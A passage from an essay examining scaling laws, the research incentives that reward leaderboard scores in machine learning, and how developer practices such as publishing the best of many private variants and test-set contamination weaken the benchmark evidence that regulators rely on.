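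This predictability helps anyone who has to ask for money. A laboratory manager who wants ten times the chips can show investors the expected result on a curve. A researcher with an untested network design has no comparable evidence, even if the idea could be worth far more than 0.07. The Apple scientist whom Koch and Peterson quoted on guaranteed improvement described the same attraction for researchers. Somebody who needs a publishable result this year will prefer a likely small gain to an unlikely large one, if somebody else pays for the computing.

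Machine learning researchers also have few other ways to predict what will improve performance. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen describes a field that advances mostly by trial and error, with theory lagging behind the results. He thinks researchers can rely on only a handful of regularities. One is that more compute tends to improve performance, and even this holds mainly within closely related settings.

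A scaling law predicts a model's average error on text, which isn't what customers pay for, so the forecast covers less than an investor might suppose. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth curve could hide sudden changes in what a model can do, just as smooth economic growth can hide the particular inventions behind it. They also left open whether lower error would mean better performance on useful tasks.

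### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

The best-known defence of scale came out in 2019, a year before these curves. In a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn from rewards), argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in each field had tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off. The breakthrough eventually came from general methods, above all search and learning, that kept improving as computation became cheaper. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers would have liked their own insights to matter more.

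Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" rests on the falling price of computation. Within a single research project, a clever shortcut works better than waiting for faster machines, but over a few decades machines become so much faster that methods able to use them overtake it. Sutton was therefore recommending methods that can use more computation, which is somewhat different from recommending that everybody train a larger model now. People who cite the essay to support the next big training run tend to miss this distinction.

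The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that the neural networks that had done so well on photographs relied heavily on human insight. Their designers had built in the assumption that a cat is the same whether it appears on the left or the right of the picture, so the network did not have to learn to recognize it separately in every position. In Brooks's view, human ingenuity had moved from writing the program's rules to designing the network and preparing its data. He added that networks need vastly more examples than children do, and that the steady improvement of chips, on which Sutton relied, was slowing down while the power bill grew.

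The last objection has held up worst. Chips did stop improving at the old rate, but developers bought many more of them and had new ones built specially for neural networks. Brooks's point about ingenuity has held up better, as later measurements of the value of good data show, but it weakens Sutton's argument less than it may seem to. Unlike a hand-written rule for recognising cats, an assumption about positions in a picture applies to every photograph and becomes more useful with more computation.

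### The hardware lottery

Neither essay considers that the winning methods in Sutton's history succeeded on the machines people happened to have. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, took this up in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are her main example. The mathematics for training them existed decades before they became useful. They consist largely of multiplications that can run in parallel, and ordinary processors could do only a few of these at a time. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games, were much faster at this work. Once researchers learned to program those chips, neural networks outperformed competing methods, as AlexNet did in 2012.

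An idea can lose out because it doesn't suit the available hardware. Hooker mentions capsule networks, a design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. Their operations ran poorly on the chips and software that researchers had, so it was expensive to find out how well they could work at a large size. Chip makers design their next products for methods that are already commercially successful, which makes other methods even more expensive to try.

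Hooker's argument limits what the scaling laws show without refuting them. Kaplan and colleagues found that proportions matter little within the transformer, a design that owes part of its success to how well it uses graphics chips. Their finding doesn't show how well a very different design would perform on chips made for it. That would be hard to test because someone would have to build the chips first.

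### Returns to scale by 2026

By 2025 many researchers doubted how far scale would take them. AAAI, a scientific society for AI, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report on the future of the field, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Respondents could hold that view and still expect larger models to keep improving. Hooker went further in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), arguing that the link between training compute and performance had become uncertain and was changing quickly. Small new models were beating much larger ones from a few years before, and developers could improve performance with better data, better training after the initial stage, and extra computation while a model works on its answer.

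Large models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and then post-training, in which developers shape how they solve problems and respond to people, often by reinforcement learning. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed it as a common measure of progress. It reported the loss as log-perplexity, another name for the average loss in the formulas above. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for newer models. These losses were measured on samples of OpenAI's own code, so they can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.9.

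*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The first of those lines fits the doubters' view quite well. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4's had been almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's gains in between must have come from post-training. The researchers who thought in early 2025 that pretraining had stalled were right about OpenAI at the time, but wrong if they took the stall for a limit. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the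 new figures as settling that point. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, responded with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

The steep second line is only partial evidence that scale improves models. The chart plots loss against date and doesn't show how much compute went into each model. A scaling law alone would predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before. Either OpenAI's spending on pretraining jumped or its methods improved, and probably both happened. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research all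 at once, and scaled up on computing power it already had to spare. On this account, only the last step is a gain from scale.

There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact, and the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. Two broad indexes of capability show no matching bend in 2026. METR's researchers have suggested that this could be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has reviewed this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual work.

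### Separating compute from better methods

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) held compute fixed to measure the gains from better text and better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained recipes from some years on text from others and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of improvements in text had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about 1/44 of the compute.

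The budget in this experiment was nearly 60,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, and the gains may differ for large models. Still, the result counts against the view that progress comes from size alone. It also supports Brooks, since much of the improvement in the text came from people finding better ways to extract, select and filter it.

Gains from post-training are harder to classify as the result of method or scale. GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a change in method, but it also uses a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up in three of four measures of capability to the arrival of models that reason at length before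 they answer. Over the same few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so nobody can cleanly attribute the gain to any one of these changes. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at a coding task and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen steeply. Better methods explain some of the fall, but cheaper chips and price competition between suppliers may too, and prices alone don't show how much each contributed.

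These results weaken Hooker's argument against scale, which compares small new models with large old ones. That comparison changes the recipe and the size together. A new recipe that lets a small model match an old large one will usually make a new large model better still, so a company that can afford to will use both. But Hooker is plainly right that FLOP counts become a poorer guide each year to what a model can do, and lawmakers who write thresholds in FLOP have to account for that.

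### A method that works, or also a norm?

Larger scale often improves results, though with diminishing returns and a lot of help from other factors. But the scale norm, as defined earlier, also requires that people favour scale, or expect it of one another, where it does not help.

The oversized models of 2020 to 2022 look like a mistake that developers corrected, rather than evidence that they were conforming to an expectation of size. Developers built models of up to 530 billion parameters when smaller ones trained on more data would have done better for the same money. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote of a "race to train larger and larger models", but the developers were roughly following the recommendation of a respectable paper, and practice changed when a better analysis appeared. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how developers now often go past 20 tokens per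 parameter on purpose, accepting a slightly worse result for their training budget to get a small model that is cheap to run. If they had merely been conforming to an expectation of size, they would have been slower to shrink their models.

The anthropologist Nick Seaver provides better evidence in *Care and Scale*, based on several years among engineers who build programs that recommend music. He watched them work and listened to what they thought of each other's systems. For these engineers, he writes, "a system only works if it works at large scale". Scale here means the number of listeners and songs a system can handle, rather than its parameters or FLOP. The engineers had a practical reason for this view, since Spotify had more than 356 million users and 70 million tracks, too many for any staff to match by hand.

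One of the engineers, Brian Whitman, objected to the common view that a large system must be careless. He drew a chart with care on one axis and scale on the other. He placed his own company high on both, and collaborative filtering, the most widely used automatic technique, low on both. Collaborative filtering recommends songs based on what other people have played, so it can't recommend a song that nobody has played yet. Whitman counted this as a failure of scale, so even his argument for care assumed that a good system had to cover every song.

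This complicates the test, because if engineers count a system as working only when it is large, the claim that they pursue scale because it works becomes partly circular. One therefore has to ask what the system was for. In 2015 Seaver tried The Yams, a small Brooklyn company whose staff made playlists by hand and sent them by text message. His playlist of twenty songs took over a week to arrive and came with a 250-word note. When Seaver joked online about the delay, Ben Fields, a computer scientist who had written a doctoral thesis on automatic playlists, replied, "Who could guess that human intervention doesn't scale." The company answered that it wasn't trying to scale and only wanted to find people who liked what it did.

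It later closed the service, and Fields may have been right about the business. But he was judging The Yams by a goal it had not adopted, and he could expect his audience to get the joke. This is a single, fairly friendly exchange from a neighbouring industry, but it provides evidence that a count of large models can't, because it shows one practitioner expecting scale of somebody else and mocking its absence.

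## What does the field reward, and how does that steer researchers?

Published papers provide much broader evidence of what the field expects of its members than one joke about a playlist company. Researchers have a few pages to convince reviewers that their work matters, so the qualities they praise in it show what they think reviewers want.

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions line by line and noted every property the papers presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

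| Finding | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Values performance | 96% |
| Values generalization (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Values building on past work | 88% |
| Values quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Values efficiency | 84% |
| Values novelty | 77% |
| Mentions no societal need | 68% |
| Mentions no possible negative effect | 98% |

Of the papers that mentioned a societal need, about half did not explain how the research would meet it. Only 4% of all the papers explained this rigorously. One paper discussed possible harm and another mentioned it in passing. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

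Performance nearly always meant the share of correct answers, with every test example counted equally. Birhane and colleagues point out that this is a choice, because it gives little weight to rare cases in the data, such as the crossed sevens in the digit contest.

Although 84% of the papers valued efficiency, only 15% of those valued needing few resources. Researchers more often praised an efficient method because it let them train a larger model, or use more data, on the same machines. Their interest in efficiency therefore often supports the scale norm, and may not reassure an official worried about electricity use.

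The share of the papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. The later figure is 79% when corporate funding is included. Birhane and colleagues argue that the field's leading values favour those who already have power, and note that the trend is consistent with this. It is also consistent with companies hiring people who were already writing influential papers, and a count of affiliations can't distinguish the two explanations.

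### How far the annotations can be trusted

Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because these both reflect and shape what the field values. This suits a study of what the field rewards, but the percentages don't describe an ordinary paper. In an automated count that they cite, 30% of ICML papers and 35% of NeurIPS papers in 2019 had company authors, compared with 55% in their own sample. Citations may also favour papers about methods, since everyone who later uses a method or tries to beat it has to cite it.

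Agreement between annotators was uneven. For the values in each paper, their kappa was 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They gave the same answer 87% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance, because most values are absent from most sentences. Two people who each tick a box for a random tenth of the sentences will agree on 82% of them. Kappa was higher for whether a paper mentioned a societal need (0.60) or a negative effect (0.79). The 68% and the 98% are therefore more reliable than the figures for individual values, and the gap between 89% for generalization and 84% for efficiency means very little.

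Counting mentions also doesn't measure how much weight each one carries. One sentence that the annotators filed under performance mentions a method's impressive results, but its main point is that the method needs 450 graphics processors for three or four days.

The papers' silence about harm is harder to interpret. The sample includes work on projecting a vector onto a geometric shape, where few readers would expect a paragraph on dangers. It also includes work on swapping faces in video and identifying people in photographs, where the dangers were well known and the papers still did not mention them. Even there, silence does not prove that the researchers were indifferent. Conference papers are short, and NeurIPS did not yet require a statement on a paper's wider impact. The annotators also skipped the middle sections of each paper. The safest reading, and the one more relevant to the field's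 norms, is that researchers did not expect to gain anything by discussing harm or to lose anything by leaving it out.

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 32 subfields between 2013 and 2022. They hand-labelled 1,032 sentences for ten values, then built word lists to find the same values automatically. On held-out test sentences, the word lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed sentences and false alarms.

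Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, which agrees with the older, smaller study. Researchers outside AI who design processors and operating systems also stress performance, along with efficiency. Subfields that border on other disciplines, such as computational biology and the study of how people use computers, emphasized openness more and novelty less. In the AI subfields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that researchers learned to state their values more clearly, but researchers may also have learned to promote their work.

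Abstracts have even less room than introductions to discuss possible harms, so this larger study can't show what it means when papers don't mention them. Neither study includes papers written after chatbots became a mass product.

### From choosing a problem to getting a job

Following a doctoral student from choosing a topic to looking for a job shows how rewards could produce the values found in published papers. Researchers have measured some steps in this process, while others are only plausible.

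**Choosing a problem.** An established benchmark gives a student free data, scoring code, rival results and an audience that already cares about the score, none of which come with a new problem. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) traced which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Within most research topics, researchers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, many of which had been made for a different task. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. A small group of universities and companies therefore had a large influence on what other researchers tried to improve, whether or not they intended to.

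Measurements show that researchers concentrate on the same datasets, but not why. They may do this because reviewers expect it or because results are hard to compare otherwise. Competition can also push researchers away from crowded benchmarks. One language researcher interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* looked for tasks that leaderboards covered badly, because the popular tasks had little room left for improvement.

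**Comparison with the state of the art.** For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. All three who worked on natural language processing said reviewers expect a comparison with state-of-the-art (SOTA) models. One called it "a tradition that you have to compare your methods with highest SOTA". The two who studied how people use computers reported no such pressure, and one said reviewers in that field accept papers whose models are no longer the newest. The two in systems and privacy said their fields judge work by theoretical guarantees, such as a proof that a method protects privacy.

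The language researchers' answers are evidence of the normative expectations in Bicchieri's definition. The contrast between subfields also fits that definition, although part of it may come from the subject matter, since the correctness of a proof about privacy doesn't depend on the latest model's scores.

One participant also gave evidence of the scale norm, saying that reviewers sometimes asked why a study had not used larger models, although an academic budget could not pay for them. This is sometimes a fair scientific question, since a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. But when researchers cannot afford the larger experiment, the request penalizes them for having less money. A single participant in one small study reported this, so how often it happens is unknown.

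The comparison with the best rival also puts new ideas at a disadvantage. Suppose the Lagos team invents a new kind of digit classifier. Its first version gets 97.9% right, and two more years of work would bring it to 99%. In the same few months, the Lyon team adjusts the old method and raises its score from 98.5% to 98.6%. A reviewer who compares this year's scores will prefer Lyon's paper, even though the old method has had years of small adjustments by many teams and the new one has had none. Nobody knows how many good ideas have failed this way, because researchers rarely write up methods they abandoned.

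**Getting past the reviewers.** Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives a figure of 30,709 for 2026, citing the Japanese research institute RIKEN. That is 42% more than in 2025.

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all of the growth in computer science papers to growth in the number of people publishing. The finding holds for preprints, for a large index of published work and for submissions to ICLR, another leading conference. This growth is therefore poor evidence that the field's incentives have made individual researchers write more papers.

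Newcomers can also review, and NeurIPS's list of reviewers grew by 50% between 2024 and 2025 while submissions grew by 38%, according to the conferences' own counts collected in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). The number of area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a batch of papers and recommend decisions, grew more slowly than submissions, which rose from 11.2 per area chair to 13.0. These totals don't establish that any particular reviewer had more to read, a caution *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives about similar figures for ICLR.

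The quality of reviewing offers better evidence of strain. The NeurIPS chairs wrote that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that inexperienced people handle a paper. They also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion. The number of papers under review at ICLR more than doubled for the 2027 conference, to 40,458, and *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) found that each paper received less review than the year before.

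Even conscientious reviewers have little time. Arbuzov and colleagues allow two hours for a proper review, or about 184,000 hours for NeurIPS in 2026 at three reviews per paper. In two hours a reviewer can easily check that a new method outscores the old one, but working out whether the benchmark measures what the paper assumes could take days. Hurried reviewers probably rely on the score for this reason, though this is an inference. An experiment could test it more directly by giving reviewers two versions of the same paper that differ only in whether the method ranks first or second.

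NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of its submissions in 2025. In 2014 and again in 2021, it had two independent committees review the same sample of papers, and each time the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. This counts against the simplest account of the optimisation norm, in which reviewers just reward the highest score, because both committees saw the same results and should have agreed much more often if that were true. The experiments fit better with Koch and Peterson's finding that a state-of-the-art result was necessary but not sufficient for acceptance at the major venues. A high score may get reviewers to take a paper seriously, after which taste and luck have more influence.

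Birhane and colleagues describe acceptance at the top conferences as a valuable commodity that people use to evaluate researchers. Hardly anyone in the field would dispute this, but neither their study nor the interviews measured how much one more accepted paper improves a candidate's chances of being hired. The incentive to publish more papers is much stronger if hiring committees count them instead of reading them.

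### An invented example

To illustrate how strong the incentive would be if committees did count papers, suppose a student can write one of two kinds, with invented numbers for each. A benchmark paper, which raises the best score on a known test, takes six months and has a 40% chance of acceptance. A validity study, which examines whether the test measures what people say it measures, takes twelve months and has a 20% chance.

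If a paper takes $t$ months and reviewers accept it with probability $p$, the expected number of accepted papers per year is

$$\frac{12}{t}\,p.$$

This gives $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ expected acceptances for benchmark papers and $1 \times 0.2 = 0.2$ for validity studies, a ratio of four to one. If reviewers accepted 40% of each, benchmark papers would still lead by two to one because they take half as long. A validity study would need an 80% chance of acceptance to match them.

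The student also risks finishing with no accepted papers. Two years is enough time for four benchmark papers or two validity studies. The chance of at least one acceptance is $1 - 0.6^4$, or 87%, with four benchmark papers and $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, with two validity studies. A cautious student might choose benchmarks for this reason alone, even if one validity study counted for as much as four benchmark papers.

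So far the example treats a rejected paper as lost, although researchers normally revise it and submit it elsewhere. Say that each revision takes one month, that the chance of acceptance is the same every time, and that the student works on something else while waiting for a decision. On average a paper then needs $1/p$ submissions, so the number of accepted papers per year becomes

$$\frac{12}{t + (1/p - 1)}.$$

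| | Benchmark paper | Validity study |
|---|---|---|
| Months of work before first submission | 6 | 12 |
| Chance of acceptance per submission | 40% | 20% |
| Accepted papers per year without resubmission | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average submissions until acceptance | 2.5 | 5 |
| Accepted papers per year with resubmission | 1.6 | 0.75 |

Resubmission cuts the advantage of benchmark papers from fourfold to about twofold. Most of the remaining advantage comes from the difference in working time, which reviewers don't control. On these numbers, persuading reviewers to be more lenient toward validity studies would help less than making the studies quicker to do or giving more credit for each one. Students who write validity studies also go through twice as many rounds of review per paper. Many people would find this the worst part, but it isn't included in the formula.

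The result depends entirely on the assumptions. A good validity study might attract attention for years while a benchmark paper loses its record in months, and a hiring committee that reads the work could prefer the study. Most students also consider more than the number of papers they expect to write when they choose a topic. But the example shows that the incentive can work even if nobody admires leaderboards, because a student who thinks validity is the more important subject still faces the same odds.

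### Distrust without defection

The interviews in *The Trust Paradox* suggest that many researchers are in roughly that position. Seven of the eight participants knew that companies could tune a model to a fixed benchmark. Seven said they relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations, ahead of any ranking, when choosing a language model for their own work. One said that leaderboards serve as "a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a first guess to refine by trying the models.

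The counts in Sadeghi and colleagues' study don't support their conclusion that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about the leaderboards before the study, one of them had never checked a ranking, and only three described using rankings to narrow down their options. At most, the conclusion applies to the few who followed leaderboards. The report of pressure from reviewers is better supported, since all three language researchers gave it independently, but three people can't show how widespread the pressure is.

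The study offers some evidence that the optimisation norm may not depend on pluralistic ignorance, the mistaken belief that one's colleagues approve of it. The participants seem to have been fairly open about their doubts, and they relied on one another's opinions more than on published scores. The language researchers made the comparisons because they expected reviewers to ask for them, and they could expect this without misjudging anyone's private views. If this is typical, telling researchers that their colleagues are also sceptical would change little unless they also knew that reviewers would behave differently.

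### Work without a score

Researchers can give low priority to aims that results tables usually leave out, such as reducing environmental impact. Researchers at King's College London interviewed 23 machine learning practitioners, mostly in the UK, Turkey and China, and presented the results at the 2025 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Cooper reports for BCS, a professional body for computing, that many interviewees worried about the climate but treated sustainability as an optional extra. One said it was "not a metric of performance". A doctoral student expected their supervisor to react badly if they refused on environmental grounds to use the university's supercomputer.

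These remarks support caution in interpreting papers that don't mention energy use, since researchers may feel guilty about the electricity they use and still not report it. The interviews also suggest a different explanation. Many participants ran small models, often on their own machines, and thought the damage they caused was trivial compared with that of large language models. Some of them were probably right. These participants left out energy figures because they thought them unimportant, so no pressure from reviewers was needed.

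A person in charge of responsible AI told the interviewers that colleagues were debating whether to add sustainability to their measures. "It should be," the person said. "But we don't know how to measure that." The OECD principles are of little help here because they set no quantity for environmental protection. Even someone whose job is to look after these aims felt unable to adopt one without a number for it, which shows how far the habit of scoring reaches.

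Work on data used to be in a similar position. In 2021 Sambasivan, Kapania, Highfill and colleagues published interviews with 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States who were building AI for uses such as health care and farming. Their title, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, was a participant's complaint. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", where an early fault in the data causes problems much later, often after the system is in use. Participants knew that the data mattered, but collecting and labelling it carefully brought less recognition than building a new model.

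This no longer describes the leading laboratories. Better training text has given developers large gains with the same computing power, so they invest in it. NeurIPS runs a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. The change seems to have come more from the discovery that better data improves results than from a new respect for careful work. It benefits the kind of data work that raises a score, such as filtering web pages. Checking whether a clinic's records leave out its poorest patients may lower the score or leave it unchanged, and the researcher who does it still has to justify the months of work in some other way.

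## Does competition over benchmarks spoil the evidence that overseers need?

Regulators, auditors and developers' own safety staff also read benchmark scores, but they need evidence of how a model will behave once people use it, not just how it ranks. A postal regulator who learns that a digit classifier scored 98.5% would like to conclude that it will misread about 15 of every 1,000 digits on real envelopes. That conclusion holds only if the score comes from a typical test rather than the luckiest of many, the developer did not train the classifier on the test images, and those images resemble the digits people write on envelopes.

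Competition gives developers a motive to weaken each of these conditions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites Goodhart's law in warning against relying too heavily on a single leaderboard. Scores and performance in use may rise together until developers find easier ways to raise scores than improving the model. Goodhart's law does not predict how far the two will diverge. The rankings of older image classifiers held up well after years of competition, so the damage has to be measured case by case.

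### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The company LMArena turns the votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that it beats model $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

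LMArena converts strengths to points so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and could publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same few months. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

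Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants and publishes the highest score. Each score is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the ten errors is below $x$ standard deviations only if all ten are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^{10}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $x$. This probability is one half when $\Phi(x) \approx 0.933$, or $x \approx 1.5$, so the published score has about an even chance of being at least $1.5\sigma$ too high. On average, it is too high by about $1.54\sigma$, compared with $0.56\sigma$ for the better of two variants and about $2\sigma$ for the best of 27.

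Singh's team tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, $\sigma$ is about 11 points, so a developer would gain about 16 points by picking the best of ten identical variants and about 21 by picking the best of 27.

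LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that the margins of the two copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can choose which score to publish can benefit from ordinary noise. LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ten identical variants would produce a gain of 100 points by luck alone only if $\sigma$ were about 65, six times what the experiment with the two copies suggests.

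Real variants also differ in quality, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best one is a service. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the random error. The highest-scoring of ten will score about 24 points above the average variant, with about 12 points real and 12 due to luck. Further votes on the released model gradually remove the luck. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. But if LMArena keeps counting the earlier votes, 2,000 new ones added to 2,000 old ones remove only half of the luck.

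More votes can't correct for the voters' tastes. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Arena voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length, whether or not these make an answer better. A variant chosen for its score may therefore be better at winning votes without being any more accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it applies even when every vote is honest.

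The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many variants as it has capacity for. It also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the published policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the leaderboard version was the one the public could use. This is a more practical concern for officials, because a score for a different version is weak evidence about a product. Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every result permanently and limit the number of private variants. If officials knew how many variants a developer had tried, they could at least estimate how much of the winning score was luck.

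### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when test questions, their answers or close copies of them get into a model's training data. This can happen without cheating, because many benchmarks are on the web, where developers get much of their training text. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. Models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same sort, probably because their training data included some of the original ones.

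Developers can also gain from training on material that merely resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, varying only the share of training examples from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the version without Arena examples beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% Arena examples beat it 49.9% of the time. Scores on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so a large improvement on one test need not carry over to another. LMArena objects that an AI judge scored ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show a gain in human votes.

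Since outsiders rarely know what a company trained on, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how much contamination a developer would need to reach first place. It treats a benchmark made up of many datasets as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates. Training on a dataset is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up. The amount of contamination needed depends on how the organisers combine the results.

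Most benchmarks take the plain average. Let $m$ be the number of datasets and $\Delta$ the gap between a model's average and the leader's. Let $G_{(1)} \ge G_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the most the model could gain on each dataset, from largest to smallest. The developer needs the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)} \ge m\Delta.$$

Suppose a model is 5 points behind the leader on average over the 57 subjects of MMLU, so it has $57 \times 5 = 285$ points to make up. If it scores 40% on each of its five weakest subjects and the developer trains it to 100% on those, it gains $5 \times 60 = 300$ points and takes first place.

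Another rule, the mean win rate, averages the share of rivals a model beats on each dataset. Under this rule, a gain of 60 points on one subject counts no more than the smallest gain that puts the model first there, so the developer has to cheat on many more subjects. Gordienko and colleagues calculated, for each model on two leaderboards, the minimum number of datasets its developer would have to train on. MMLU had 22 models, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, had 4,507. The table gives the medians.

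| How the leaderboard combines results | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of datasets, against each rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

These figures describe a typical model, and a model already near the top may need far fewer datasets. Under the plain average, 14% of the models on MMLU could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer. The calculation assumes that training produces a perfect score on each chosen dataset and doesn't lower the model's other scores, so a real developer would often need more datasets.

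Adding weak models can reorder the leaders under the mean win rate, a weakness Hardt also found in average ranks. HELM, a widely used set of tests, switched to plain averages in 2025 partly for that reason. The analysis also applies better to deliberate cheating than to accidental contamination. A developer who picks datasets one by one has to weigh the effort and the risk of detection. But a web crawler may collect the questions for all 57 MMLU subjects from the same place, and then no method of combining the results offers much protection.

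### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, had contaminated problems and faulty scoring. It consists of 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code before the repair, then writes a change that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed those they found faulty. The results mattered for safety decisions as well as publicity, because OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework.

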